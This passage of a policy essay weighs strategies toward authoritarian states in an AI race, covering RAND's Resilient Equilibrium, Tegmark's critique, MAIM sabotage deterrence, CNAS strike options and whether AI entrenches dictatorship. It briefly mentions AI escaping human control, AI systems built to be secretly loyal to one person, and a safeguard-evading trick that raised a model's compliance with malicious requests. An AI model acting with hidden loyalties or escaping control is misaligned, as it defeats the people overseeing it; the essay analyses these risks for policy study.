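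Even in the good scenario, where the lead over China is 12 to 24 months, the CCP eventually gets equivalent AI and still governs China when it does. A lead of that length could protect Taiwan or the United States during a dangerous period. It would do much less for people in China, who would face automated repression a year or two later unless something changed inside the country in the meantime. Such a lead would also require the present gap of a few months to widen considerably.

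### Making a lead matter less

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank that works on defence, have proposed policies that do not depend on winning the AI race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, worry about an all-out race in which each side believes that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces as those forces change, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The country would then avoid disaster however the technology develops, and its leaders would keep as many options open as possible. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a related case for treating resilience as a core part of competing in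 AI.

Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, gives a fuller account of what the United States would promise. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, offers his plan as an alternative to having great powers threaten to attack each other's AI projects. He calls it Resilient Equilibrium, and it has four elements:

1. The United States and China formally commit themselves not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington also shows restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that it does not seem to want to subjugate others.
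2. The United States gathers the best possible intelligence on AI in China and elsewhere, including signs of misuse or of AI escaping human control.
3. It keeps investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind.
4. It makes its society and its AI industry resilient. This means dispersing and hardening data centres, improving cybersecurity and preparing for disasters.

Mazarr considers resilience the most important of these. He argues that the Cold War never became a direct war between the superpowers because neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back. He wants an equivalent for AI, so that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation.

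The plan depends on AI improving gradually. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields, and discoveries to take years to become products and weapons. If he is right, one country will never be so close to winning everything that the other must stop it. He grants that beliefs matter as much as reality here, and that a single dramatic threshold could change everything. Amodei thinks something like that is likely. He told Patel to expect a critical moment, or a few of them, or a window in which AI gives whoever got there first a large advantage in national security. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique of the Rideout strategy, similarly objects that if AI rapidly improves itself, resilience may only postpone a country's irrelevance.

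Game theory shows why the speed of progress matters so much to a policy of mutual restraint. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins by treating the race between America and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but if the two countries play only once, they sabotage each other.

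Playing repeatedly can change the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country gains 3 a year if both hold back and 2 a year if both sabotage. A country that sabotages alone gains 4 that year, but the other side never trusts it again. Let p be the chance each year that the contest is still open the next year. Holding back is then worth 3/(1 − p) in total, and cheating is worth 4 + 2p/(1 − p). Holding back is at least as good only if

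p ≥ 1/2

With these numbers, both governments hold back as long as they see at least an even chance that the contest will still be undecided in a year. Gradual progress keeps that probability, p, high. If leaders come to expect a decisive breakthrough, p falls and they lose their reason to hold back, so Mazarr's policy is least reliable in the situation Amodei fears most.

### Trade and shared benefits

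Patel argues for engagement on the grounds that trade raised living standards in China, not that it made the country free. Amodei had written in 2024 that American policymakers expected free trade to liberalise China and that this "very much didn't happen". That is a good answer to those policymakers, but it doesn't address Patel's argument.

Patel also pointed out that by refusing to sell chips, the United States gives up gains from trade for both countries, because American and Chinese data centres could do different work and trade the results. Amodei replied that once powerful AI exists, growth will come easily but political freedom and a fair distribution of wealth will still be hard to achieve, so policy should protect those two even if growth is somewhat slower. This is why he is willing to sell authoritarian countries cures for diseases but not chips.

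I think this is mostly a sensible line to draw. A cancer drug is of no use to the secret police, but a data centre that designs drugs can also be used to read everyone's messages. The distinction isn't perfect, because good medicine also keeps ageing dictators alive and may make their governments more popular. But withholding it would punish the people whom critics of authoritarian rule want to help. Amodei seems to have softened his position. In the entente strategy, AI's benefits were a reward for countries that supported the coalition, but in the interview he attached no such condition to the cures.

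Patel also doubted that there would be a single moment when countries settle the rules of the new order. On the present path, he said, everyone gets more AI, and it is hard to predict who will gain. The internet helped authoritarian governments more than people had expected, and AI might do the reverse. If he is right, either denying chips or selling them could hurt the wrong side.

### Why not remove these governments?

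Mazarr, Amodei and Patel disagree about chips and about how fast AI will improve, but their arguments against displacement overlap. Amodei expects that threatening to overthrow governments would cause instability, and the other two can make the same argument. Rulers who expect to survive also have something to lose, which makes bargains possible. Mazarr's mutual commitments depend on this, and so does Anthropic's hope of talking to Chinese experts about AI safety.

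Restraint is also easier to reverse, because a government can lift an export ban if the fear of permanent dictatorship turns out to be exaggerated, but it cannot undo a war. Amodei added a moral objection when he told Patel that there are "extreme actions you're not willing to take", and that it would not be right for one side to take complete control anyway.

An interventionist can answer that limiting a government's power is not worthwhile, however low the risk, if it fails to prevent entrenchment. In the calculation from the case for early displacement, an attempt at removal cut the chance of permanent entrenchment from 30 to 24 per cent and carried a 10 per cent chance of a great war. Suppose that limiting the government's power would cut the chance of entrenchment to 25 per cent and carry a 2 per cent chance of a great war. Compared with limiting its power, attempting removal would then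 prevent entrenchment in only one more case out of a hundred and cause a war in eight more. Removal would be the better choice only if a great war were less than an eighth as bad as permanent entrenchment.

But if the limits only delay entrenchment and its chance stays at 30 per cent, removal is better as long as a great war would be less than three quarters as bad as entrenchment. The choice therefore depends on whether limits prevent entrenchment or postpone it, so the shortness of Anthropic's proposed lead is a serious problem for this version of restraint.

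### Tegmark's objection to racing

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works on AI safety, attacked the entente strategy within days of its publication. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argues that it starts a "suicide race". Unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, a suicide race is one in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. He argues that if the West races to AGI, China will almost certainly race too, and both will neglect safety. Because he thinks humanity is closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, he expects the machines to end up in charge whichever country builds them first. Tegmark also notes that "scaling quickly" suits companies that want to avoid regulation, and recalls how creatively the tobacco and oil industries defended their profits.

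His alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for AI as it does for drugs and aircraft, and would forbid AGI until its developers could show, with numbers, that they could control it. He thinks the United States and China would do this out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow.

Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion about racing. It argues that a close race pushes companies to release models without proper precautions and makes governments afraid to regulate, so a comfortable lead would let both be more cautious. It adds that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In US government tests, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common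 trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

Those figures measure how easily someone can misuse a model. They provide little evidence about whether anyone could control an American AGI, which is what worries Tegmark. A lead over China makes caution possible but doesn't ensure it, because American laboratories also race against each other. Amodei conceded much of Tegmark's point in September when he called for companies to slow down, though he still considers losing control of AI a real risk but not the probable outcome.

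One reader of Tegmark's post suggested that the crux is whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. A dictator can use AI to stay in power only if the AI obeys him, so someone who is sure that nobody will control AGI has little reason to worry about AI dictatorships. Amodei fears them partly because he is more hopeful that AI can be controlled.

Tegmark's plan also has a gap, because safety standards of the kind he describes would keep AI systems from taking over but would not stop the secret police from using them. A system that reads a population's messages and reports the disloyal could be perfectly controllable, and so would count as tool AI.

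### Repression at home and aggression abroad

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, objects to dividing the world into democracies and autocracies. It argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic that does not make a country a threat to others, and that outsiders should judge a state by whether it is aggressive. By that standard, the article considers the United States the far more dangerous country, citing the Vietnam War, the governments Washington has overthrown, the wars after September 2001 and the recent seizure of Venezuela's president.

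It also faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country arms to defend itself, another sees this as aggression and arms in response, and both end up less safe. The word "entente" recalls the alliances that went to war in 1914. The magazine says Washington should instead work with China and strengthen the United Nations. The Kroc Institute for International Peace Studies also warns that a winner-takes-all approach to military AI could make conflict more likely, and recommends diplomacy.

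The distinction between repression and aggression is useful, and it counts against displacement even more than against the entente. If a government does not threaten its neighbours, the main remaining reason to remove it is to protect its own citizens, and a war would kill a great many of them. But the magazine leaves out Taiwan, which Beijing claims and has not ruled out taking by force. Past conduct is also an uncertain guide to what any state, including the United States, would do with an overwhelming lead in AI, since no state has ever had one.

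Amodei can fairly reply that he worries about the Chinese people as well as about conquest. Current Affairs agrees that it would be disturbing if AI entrenched the CCP's power over them, but sees no reason for the United States to fear this. Someone who cares about people in China for their own sake will find the magazine's response incomplete.

### The Soviet collapse as a lesson in patience

Advocates of restraint cite the end of the Soviet Union because Kennan's expectation came true without anyone having to know in advance what would bring the system down. Containment allowed time for the economy to fall behind, for three elderly leaders to die in office between 1982 and 1985, and for the party then to choose Gorbachev, who turned out to be a reformer.

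That is only one case, and others are less encouraging. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 despite heavy outside pressure, and the CCP survived the mass protests of 1989. A government that is given the opportunity to change may not take it.

AI could make the opportunity smaller. The Soviet economy suffered because the system discouraged initiative, but a closed society whose AI does the research and management might keep up with an open one. Officials who lose faith in the system matter less if AI does their work. AI would help less with succession, since rulers will still die and their heirs may fight over who controls the AI.

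Containment also had more than forty years to work, whereas Anthropic hopes for a lead of two years at most. If AI does entrench governments, a lead that short leaves almost no time for the slow decay Kennan relied on.

Advocates of restraint can reply that containment would have been the right policy even if the Soviet Union had survived, because it kept a dangerous government from dominating others and did not start a nuclear war. By that standard, limiting an AI-armed China could succeed even if the CCP ruled indefinitely. This position is coherent and perhaps the best available, but it would leave more than a billion people living under CCP rule.

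## Courses in between: change from within and attacks on AI programmes

Limiting an authoritarian government's power does little for the people who live under it. Some writers who do not want to overthrow such governments by force would therefore help those people resist or change their rulers themselves. Others care less about who governs a country than about what its AI could do, and would attack the AI programme but leave the government in place. Both courses combine elements of intervention and restraint.

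### A personal AI for every citizen

Amodei told Patel that his idea of giving everyone in an authoritarian country a protective AI model could turn out in two ways. In the milder version, the government survives but has to tolerate the models, because it cannot take them away and stay in power. In the more radical version, which he hopes for, the models have what he called a "dissolving effect", and authoritarian countries collapse from within. He did not claim to know whether either would happen. He advised thinking of ten things to try, seeing which work, and replacing the rest.

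Amodei did not explain how such a model would protect anyone. It could plausibly encrypt messages, spot spyware on a phone and warn its owner that a post will attract the police. It could do very little about street cameras, bank records or a neighbour who informs. It would also have to run on a server or on the user's own device, and a government can block connections to servers abroad and decide which phones and apps shops may sell. People in China can already download open models and run them on their own computers, which is probably the closest thing to Amodei's idea so far. But the state can use much larger models against them.

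The milder version depends on the technology being too useful to ban. A small precedent is GitHub, a website where programmers share code, which Chinese censors blocked in January 2013 and unblocked within days after Chinese programmers protested. But those programmers had no good substitute for GitHub, whereas Chinese companies make very good AI. Beijing can therefore allow only the assistants it monitors, and would lose little economically by doing so.

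### What internet-freedom programmes achieved

The American government has paid for tools against censorship and surveillance for well over a decade. Hillary Clinton, as secretary of state, made internet freedom an aim of foreign policy in 2010. The government-funded Open Technology Fund later supported Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which website, and the encrypted messenger Signal. WhatsApp has since adopted Signal's encryption, so this money helped develop technology that now protects the messages of more than a billion people.

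Other projects went badly. The makers of Haystack, a program meant to help Iranians get past censorship, withdrew it in 2010 after outside experts found flaws that could have exposed its users. In Cuba, the American aid agency USAID secretly set up a text-message network called ZunZuneo. The agency attracted tens of thousands of subscribers with harmless content and planned to introduce politics later. The Associated Press revealed USAID's role in 2014. The subscribers had not known that the network was an American government project, but the Cuban government could still have punished them for using it.

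Even tools that work have little effect unless people want to use them. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this in an experiment with university students in Beijing, published in 2019. They gave the students free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. Students whom the researchers also encouraged for a while to read foreign news kept reading it afterwards, and their beliefs and political attitudes changed substantially. But they told others little of what they learned. Chen and Yang concluded that Chinese censorship could survive even if many people got round it.

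A personal AI might do better on this point than an app for getting around censorship, because it could bring up the news without anyone looking for it. Whether it would depends on who trained it. An assistant from a Chinese company will follow the official line, and people may distrust one funded by a foreign government.

The record supports Amodei's milder hope more than his radical one. Encryption has protected many people, but it is hard to name a government that fell because of it. The programmes have also relied on private companies that must obey local law. In 2017, for instance, Apple removed many censorship-evading apps from its Chinese store.

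### Offering AI's benefits in return for reform

Anders Corr, a political scientist who publishes the *Journal of Political Risk*, would use AI as payment as well as a tool. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, develops the "entente strategy" from Amodei's 2024 essay into a sequence of steps:

1. Democracies secure a monopoly over the most powerful forms of AI.
2. They offer China civilian goods and services made with it, on condition that Beijing stops its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea.
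3. They use AI to defeat Chinese censorship, so that people in China can learn about democracy.
4. The Chinese people build a political movement strong enough to win democratic reforms.

Corr also thinks democracies could trade the benefits of AI directly for reforms. If AI brings the enormous advances in health, education and wealth that he expects, Beijing might voluntarily lift its censorship to get them. He wants the G7 and NATO to set up a joint task force within months because he thinks such AI could arrive in as little as five years.

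The monopoly is the weakest part of the plan, because China's best models are only months behind the American ones. A government that can make something nearly as good at home will not give up its hold on power to get it. Even if the monopoly existed, the promised goods would make the CCP richer and perhaps more popular, which is the opposite of what Pottinger and Gallagher recommend.

The order of the steps is also a problem. Corr's second step requires Beijing to change its behaviour abroad, and a government that meant to stay in office might agree to that if offered enough in return. But Chinese officials would see that the third step breaks their control of information whether or not they have kept the peace, which gives them a reason to refuse the earlier bargain. Democracies might get further by offering the goods for non-aggression alone, though they would then have to give up on reform.

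Offers of this kind have sometimes worked. The European Union persuaded former communist countries to reform their courts and their laws on minorities in return for membership. But the politicians who made those reforms were elected, wanted to join, and could expect to survive the changes. Chen and Yang's experiment also casts doubt on Corr's fourth step, since uncensored information did not spread far beyond the students who read it.

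### How a threatened government would see it

A ruler has little reason to care whether he loses power to foreign troops or to his own citizens using foreign software. Chinese Communists have warned for decades about "peaceful evolution", their name for a supposed Western plan to bring down socialist states through ideas and exchanges instead of force. A 2013 party directive, Document No. 9, listed constitutional democracy, civil society and Western ideas of journalism among the threats to the party's rule. Beijing would therefore see a programme to give every Chinese citizen a protective AI as an attempt at regime change, and it would be right if the programme undermined the regime as Amodei hopes.

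Such hostility need not lead to war. Moscow jammed Western radio stations for much of the Cold War but did not go to war over them. A government that already believes foreigners are trying to undermine it may not become much more alarmed when they offer its citizens another app. Users are most at risk, because the police can treat anyone who has the app as a foreign agent.

Amodei's support for intelligence services that "disrupt and degrade" autocracies from the inside is harder to defend on these grounds. A citizen can choose whether to install an app, but nobody in the country chooses a foreign agency's covert operation, and the government cannot tell how far it will go. An agency that breaks into a surveillance system to hinder the secret police could use the same access to help army officers plot a coup. If rulers believe that covert disruption is meant to overthrow them, it could cause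 the same instability that Amodei fears from an open commitment to do so.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) described a form of deterrence based on the threat of attacks on AI programmes, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that any state's bid for dominance through AI endangers all the others, because the state could lose control of its AI in the rush, putting everyone in danger, or keep control and be able to threaten its rivals' survival. Rivals have a reason to sabotage the project in either case, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to make the bid.

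MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, a state has to act before a rival has harmed it, based on its judgement of what a data centre will produce. MAIM therefore relies on the threat of preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

The possible attacks, from least to most severe, are cyberattacks on data centres and covert physical sabotage, open strikes with conventional weapons, and attacks involving nuclear weapons. A state would start with the less severe attacks and escalate only if the other side continued its AI programme, which gives both states time to negotiate.

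MAIM applies to democracies as much as to dictatorships, because the prospect of dominance triggers it, whatever the form of government. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur in his paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He adds that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it has no other way to compete in AI.

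This complicates the version of restraint that relies on a lead. Delaney points out that reaching superintelligence a week early would not make anyone supreme. Supremacy depends on the size of the gap, so China has little to fear if its AI stays nearly as good as American AI. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic recommends would make democracies safer from Chinese AI, but it would also give China a stronger reason to attack American data centres.

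### How likely is MAIM to work?

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is, assuming that the ones before it hold:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
2. China will then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

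Multiplied together, these figures give about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM slows AI down as its proponents expect. They also imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China's attacks succeed but the United States refuses to back down. That refusal need not lead to war, since the Americans might simply carry on in better-protected data centres, but war is most likely in this outcome. In the remaining 58 per cent of cases, China either does not expect to lose its power or fails to delay American AI by six months.

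Delaney uses "losing nearly all its power" to mean that the CCP falls or that China stops being a great power. He expects China not to trust the United States to respect its sovereignty, partly because Washington has sometimes pursued regime change. Talk of displacing authoritarian governments would therefore make sabotage more likely. An American promise not to overthrow the CCP might help, but Delaney doubts that any promise Washington made beforehand would bind it once it was supreme.

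Delaney collected objections to MAIM from critics at RAND, his own institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and considered a reply by Hendrycks and a co-author. One objection is that China might not need to attack. Disabling every nuclear weapon before anyone notices would be hard even for a superintelligence, and a few dozen surviving warheads might deter the United States. China might also expect to catch up quickly, perhaps by stealing the American models, although its shortage of chips could keep it behind even with the same models.

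Another objection is that no single event marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable, whereas everyone can recognise a nuclear strike. AI that improves itself is the usual candidate for a red line, but even that happens by degrees. A country could add chips and enlarge its training runs little by little, so that its rival never had an obvious moment to act. Defenders of MAIM can reply that vague threats also deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is more careful than it would be if it expected no response. Small attacks also show the other side where the line is.

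The reply is only partly convincing. Both sides can track an aircraft on radar, but even the people working on an AI project disagree about how far along it is. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence, so they might miss the moment to act. And a government that expects a sudden breakthrough in its rival's project has no time to start with small attacks.

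The critics also doubt that the United States would give way. It might think China was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, or it might move its work underground and spread it over many sites. Delaney replies that the chips are now concentrated in a few places, and that hardening or dispersing them would take a lot of time and money. The United States would be more willing to stop if China slowed its own programme in return. He thinks China might well agree, because a government frightened enough to attack data centres should also be willing to accept limits itself.

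People who want MAIM to work recommend building data centres in remote places, so that an attack kills fewer people, and keeping security below the highest level, so that rivals can see the work and disrupt it without bombs. Mazarr's plan calls for nearly the reverse, with mutual promises not to attack and hardened data centres. Both plans need good information about what the other side is building, and Delaney supports research into verification whichever course governments choose.

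If MAIM succeeded, it would help the world avoid a rushed superintelligence, but it would leave every existing government in power. Delaney describes the best outcome as a long joint slowdown followed by a future that the United States and China share. He says the value of this outcome depends partly on how much one minds sharing the future with China, and an interventionist would mind a great deal. The CCP would also keep the AI it already has, which may be enough to tighten its control at home.

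### The CNAS recommendations on stopping China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) has considered the reverse case, in which China is ahead and the United States has to decide whether to interfere. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote its August 2026 paper on AGI. Press accounts differ about what he recommended. The OECD's AI-generated entry, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), describes military strikes as a proposal, but none of the nine recommendations in CNAS's summary calls for a strike. The closest are a scenario exercise on intervention and preparations to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI.

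Stokes wants the government to think through several options, including the strikes. He considers how a country that had fallen behind might sabotage the leader's AGI. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes him as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and also quotes the line "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." But according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes called bombing data centres the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

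At an online event in early September, Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures, but he did not call for an attack. He has acknowledged that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centres because of how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness".

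Governments can plan for a strike without wanting one, and leaders who have rehearsed a crisis may make fewer mistakes in it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes games RAND has run in which participants discuss a crisis on the way to transformative AI under a simulated national security adviser. The danger is that plans leak. If Chinese officials learn that the Pentagon has a list of data centres to hit, they may protect their programme, speed it up or draw up their own list of targets.

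Two of Stokes's other findings weaken the case for a strike. He argues that AGI would not automatically give a state dominance, because the state would still have to apply it to useful tasks at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail. He also warns that AGI may arrive gradually and that no one may be able to observe its arrival. If he is right on both points, an American president who ordered a strike would risk nuclear war to prevent an uncertain advantage, without knowing whether the strike came too early or too late.

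Theft is less dangerous than sabotage because it destroys nothing, and it could remove the fear of being left behind that makes sabotage tempting. Stokes thinks China's alleged theft of American intellectual property would justify stealing from China in return, though he notes that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to steal technological secrets. But theft would not loosen the CCP's hold on China, and China would keep whatever the Americans copied.

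### Data centres as targets in the Gulf

In March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to The Intercept (2026), this was the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, report that the drones hit two centres in the Emirates and damaged one in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power.

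Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that the sites supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. An article from Georgia Tech gives a reason to doubt this, since American rules require cloud companies to keep government and military data in the United States or on American bases unless they have special permission. But Iran is not alone in arguing that a data centre can be a lawful target. In *Times Radio Tech Report* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, a commentator said that data centres "can very much be legitimate military targets" and that the United States had also targeted some in Iran.

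The strikes show that fairly cheap weapons can damage expensive computing sites, which is one of MAIM's assumptions. They are much weaker evidence that a state would start a conflict to stop an AI project. Iran was already at war, the centres provided ordinary cloud services to customers across the Middle East, and neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons. A Chinese attack on a training site in Texas, or an American one on a site in Inner Mongolia, would be far more serious.

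## Would AI make authoritarian rule permanent?

Export controls and sabotage both leave an authoritarian government in office. Advocates of restraint can accept this more easily if the government might still fall later from internal causes. Interventionists fear that AI would make this impossible. Their argument depends on this premise more than any other, because there is much less reason to hurry if dictatorships with AI still fall from time to time.

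### How dictatorships have fallen, and what AI would change

The way dictatorships end has changed over time. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) found that coups brought down about a third of the 198 regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests 16 per cent. Between 2001 and 2017, coups accounted for about 9 per cent and protests for 23 per cent, the same share as elections. These figures count the fall of whole regimes. Individual rulers mostly lose power to insiders, as Yoo and Moon (2025) note in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, and the regime often continues under someone else.

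A coup begins with officers or ministers who trust each other enough to discuss it. If AI read their messages, followed their cars and noticed unplanned troop movements, such discussions would become very dangerous. But the people who run the AI could attempt a coup themselves, and a few engineers may be harder to catch than dozens of officers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that someone could build AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person, and considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk.

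Mass protest depends on numbers and surprise. AI could identify organisers early, hide their posts and identify everyone who marched. Forethought adds that strikes and civil disobedience lose their force if AI can do the strikers' jobs. AI would have more trouble with protests that nobody organised, such as those that follow a fatal fire or a sudden price rise. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a 2026 commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, says that the most digitally surveilled population in the world still protests, though surveillance may well prevent some protests.

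Protesters have often won because soldiers would not shoot them. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was dead three days later. Armed drones would not change sides, so AI could close this route to ending authoritarian rule more completely than any other. But a regime would need enough machines to hold a capital city, factories to replace the broken ones, and people or robots to maintain them. Until it has these, the police can still shirk, disobey or defect after AI identifies whom to arrest, as Lian (2026) rightly argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*.

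Succession is harder to automate. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for over 35 years, and within three years of his death in 1975 the country had a democratic constitution. Better medicine might keep a ruler alive longer, and AI could watch the possible heirs. But he will die eventually, and someone must then take control of the AI.

Economic failure helped bring down Suharto in Indonesia in 1998. AI could make such failures rarer, but a government could still choose foolish aims. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in 2022 that AI can undermine autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). For example, a model that learns to produce answers the leader likes could overstate the size of the harvest.

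Defeat in war can end a dictatorship, as it did in Argentina after the junta lost the Falklands War in 1982. Nuclear weapons already protect China, Russia and North Korea from invasion. AI-controlled forces might protect other dictatorships too, but a rival with better AI could remove that protection.

A failing economy leads people to protest, and protests threaten a ruler when his soldiers hesitate to suppress them. If machines replace those soldiers, protests and strikes lose much of their power, so a government could become far more secure without solving its economic problems.

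### Why rulers might need their people less

Von Knebel makes a broader argument, about the population as a whole, in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a paper for a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. He considers which explanations for the rise of modern democracy would still hold after automation. He argues that elites gave people the vote partly because they needed them as soldiers and educated workers. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws, for instance, came around the time of major wars. Democracies also had an advantage in handling information, which Soviet planners never managed well.

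Automation could remove these democratic advantages. Drones would reduce the need for soldiers, AI would reduce the need for skilled workers, and a central government could process far more information. Von Knebel thinks democracies are most likely to lose their advantage in processing information. He compares the result of automation to the Gulf monarchies, where rulers can use oil revenue to buy support with public services and have little need to share power.

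The paper explains why rulers might have less reason to give up power voluntarily, but it doesn't show that nobody could take it from them. It rests on a literature review, and von Knebel admits that modern democracy is too young to offer much data. He also mentions that autonomous weapons may spread to groups outside governments over the next two decades, which could help rebels. Rulers might then have to fear their subjects again, but everyone else might have to fear these armed groups too.

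### Loyal subordinates and competent ones

Dictators need capable people but have reason to fear them. A general who wins wars is also well placed to lead a coup, so rulers often promote loyal but mediocre people and govern badly as a result. Political scientists call this the loyalty–competence trade-off. In October 2026 the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *Foreign Affairs* that AI offers dictators two ways to escape this trade-off. Gunitsky explains them in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026).

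A ruler can use AI to watch his subordinates. Software can detect changes in an official's spending or meetings, and unlike a human informer, it has no interests of its own. A Chinese anti-corruption system called Zero Trust cross-checked over 150 official databases and identified 8,700 officials suspected of embezzling money or favouring relatives. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored, apparently because it was too effective.

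An authoritarian ruler can also use AI to replace his subordinates. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said that some of its presenters are not real people, and was pleased that they need no salary and cannot be arrested. They also cannot protest on air, as a Russian television employee did in 2022 by interrupting the news with an anti-war sign. Russia's digital minister has said that AI could replace half the country's officials, and the United Arab Emirates plans to hand half of its federal government operations to AI agents within two years. These are only announcements, and automating a lot of paperwork would not necessarily make a government harder to overthrow.

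Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that either way out would free the ruler from depending on other people. Someone has to build, maintain and retrain the AI, and the ruler cannot judge their work. So he trades a large group of unreliable people for a much smaller and less visible one. They call the members of this smaller group "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who came to sell the throne they protected. These engineers could decide which threats the ruler hears about, or delay an alert by a few hours while a challenger marches on the capital.

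There is some evidence that regimes worry about losing their computer specialists. When they began leaving Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Kremlin gave them deferments from military service and subsidised their mortgages. But Russia also needed them for its economy and its war. No group of engineers has yet brought down a dictator by leaving.

Most autocracies also have to rent their best AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre in Abu Dhabi on which the Emirates' plans depend. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. Rulers may still accept the risk of relying on foreign suppliers because they belong to no local faction, which is why monarchs have used foreign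 guards for centuries.

The praetorian argument is strongest while AI systems need human engineers. Gunitsky expects them to need engineers for the foreseeable future, although a prominent AI researcher he met was convinced they would not. Amodei wrote in January that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and might be only a year or two from building its next generation by itself. If he is right, the engineers could soon lose their power. A dictator without engineers would still have to trust the AI, including whatever its original makers had built into it.

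### Mistakes and missing information

Even loyal AI makes mistakes. A program that predicts who will cause trouble gives each person a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score justifies action. A low threshold catches more innocent people, whose families may then become opponents, while a high one misses real conspirators. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* and argue that no amount of data or engineering will remove it.

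Opponents who will actually organise are rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose that a country has a billion adults, of whom 100,000 would organise against the government. With invented error rates, the results might look like this:

| System | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 99,000 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| High threshold | 80,000 | 20,000 | 1 million |
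| Low threshold, much better AI | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

With the low threshold, only about one in a hundred flagged people is a real organiser. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect a government in this position to tighten control around sensitive dates and loosen it abruptly when people react, a cycle they call "threshold whiplash". Chinese officials add to the errors because Beijing judges them on stability, which gives them a reason to manipulate the figures.

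Better AI can make both kinds of mistake much less common, as the last row of the table shows. The dilemma would remain, but a government can survive some mistakes. In Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, a 2026 interview with two scholars of Chinese censorship, Molly Roberts similarly says that more accurate surveillance may cause less backlash and so become stronger. Jennifer Pan says that Chinese officials already tolerate many false positives to avoid missing anyone. She expects a backlash only when a large share of the population suffers, as it did under the covid lockdowns.

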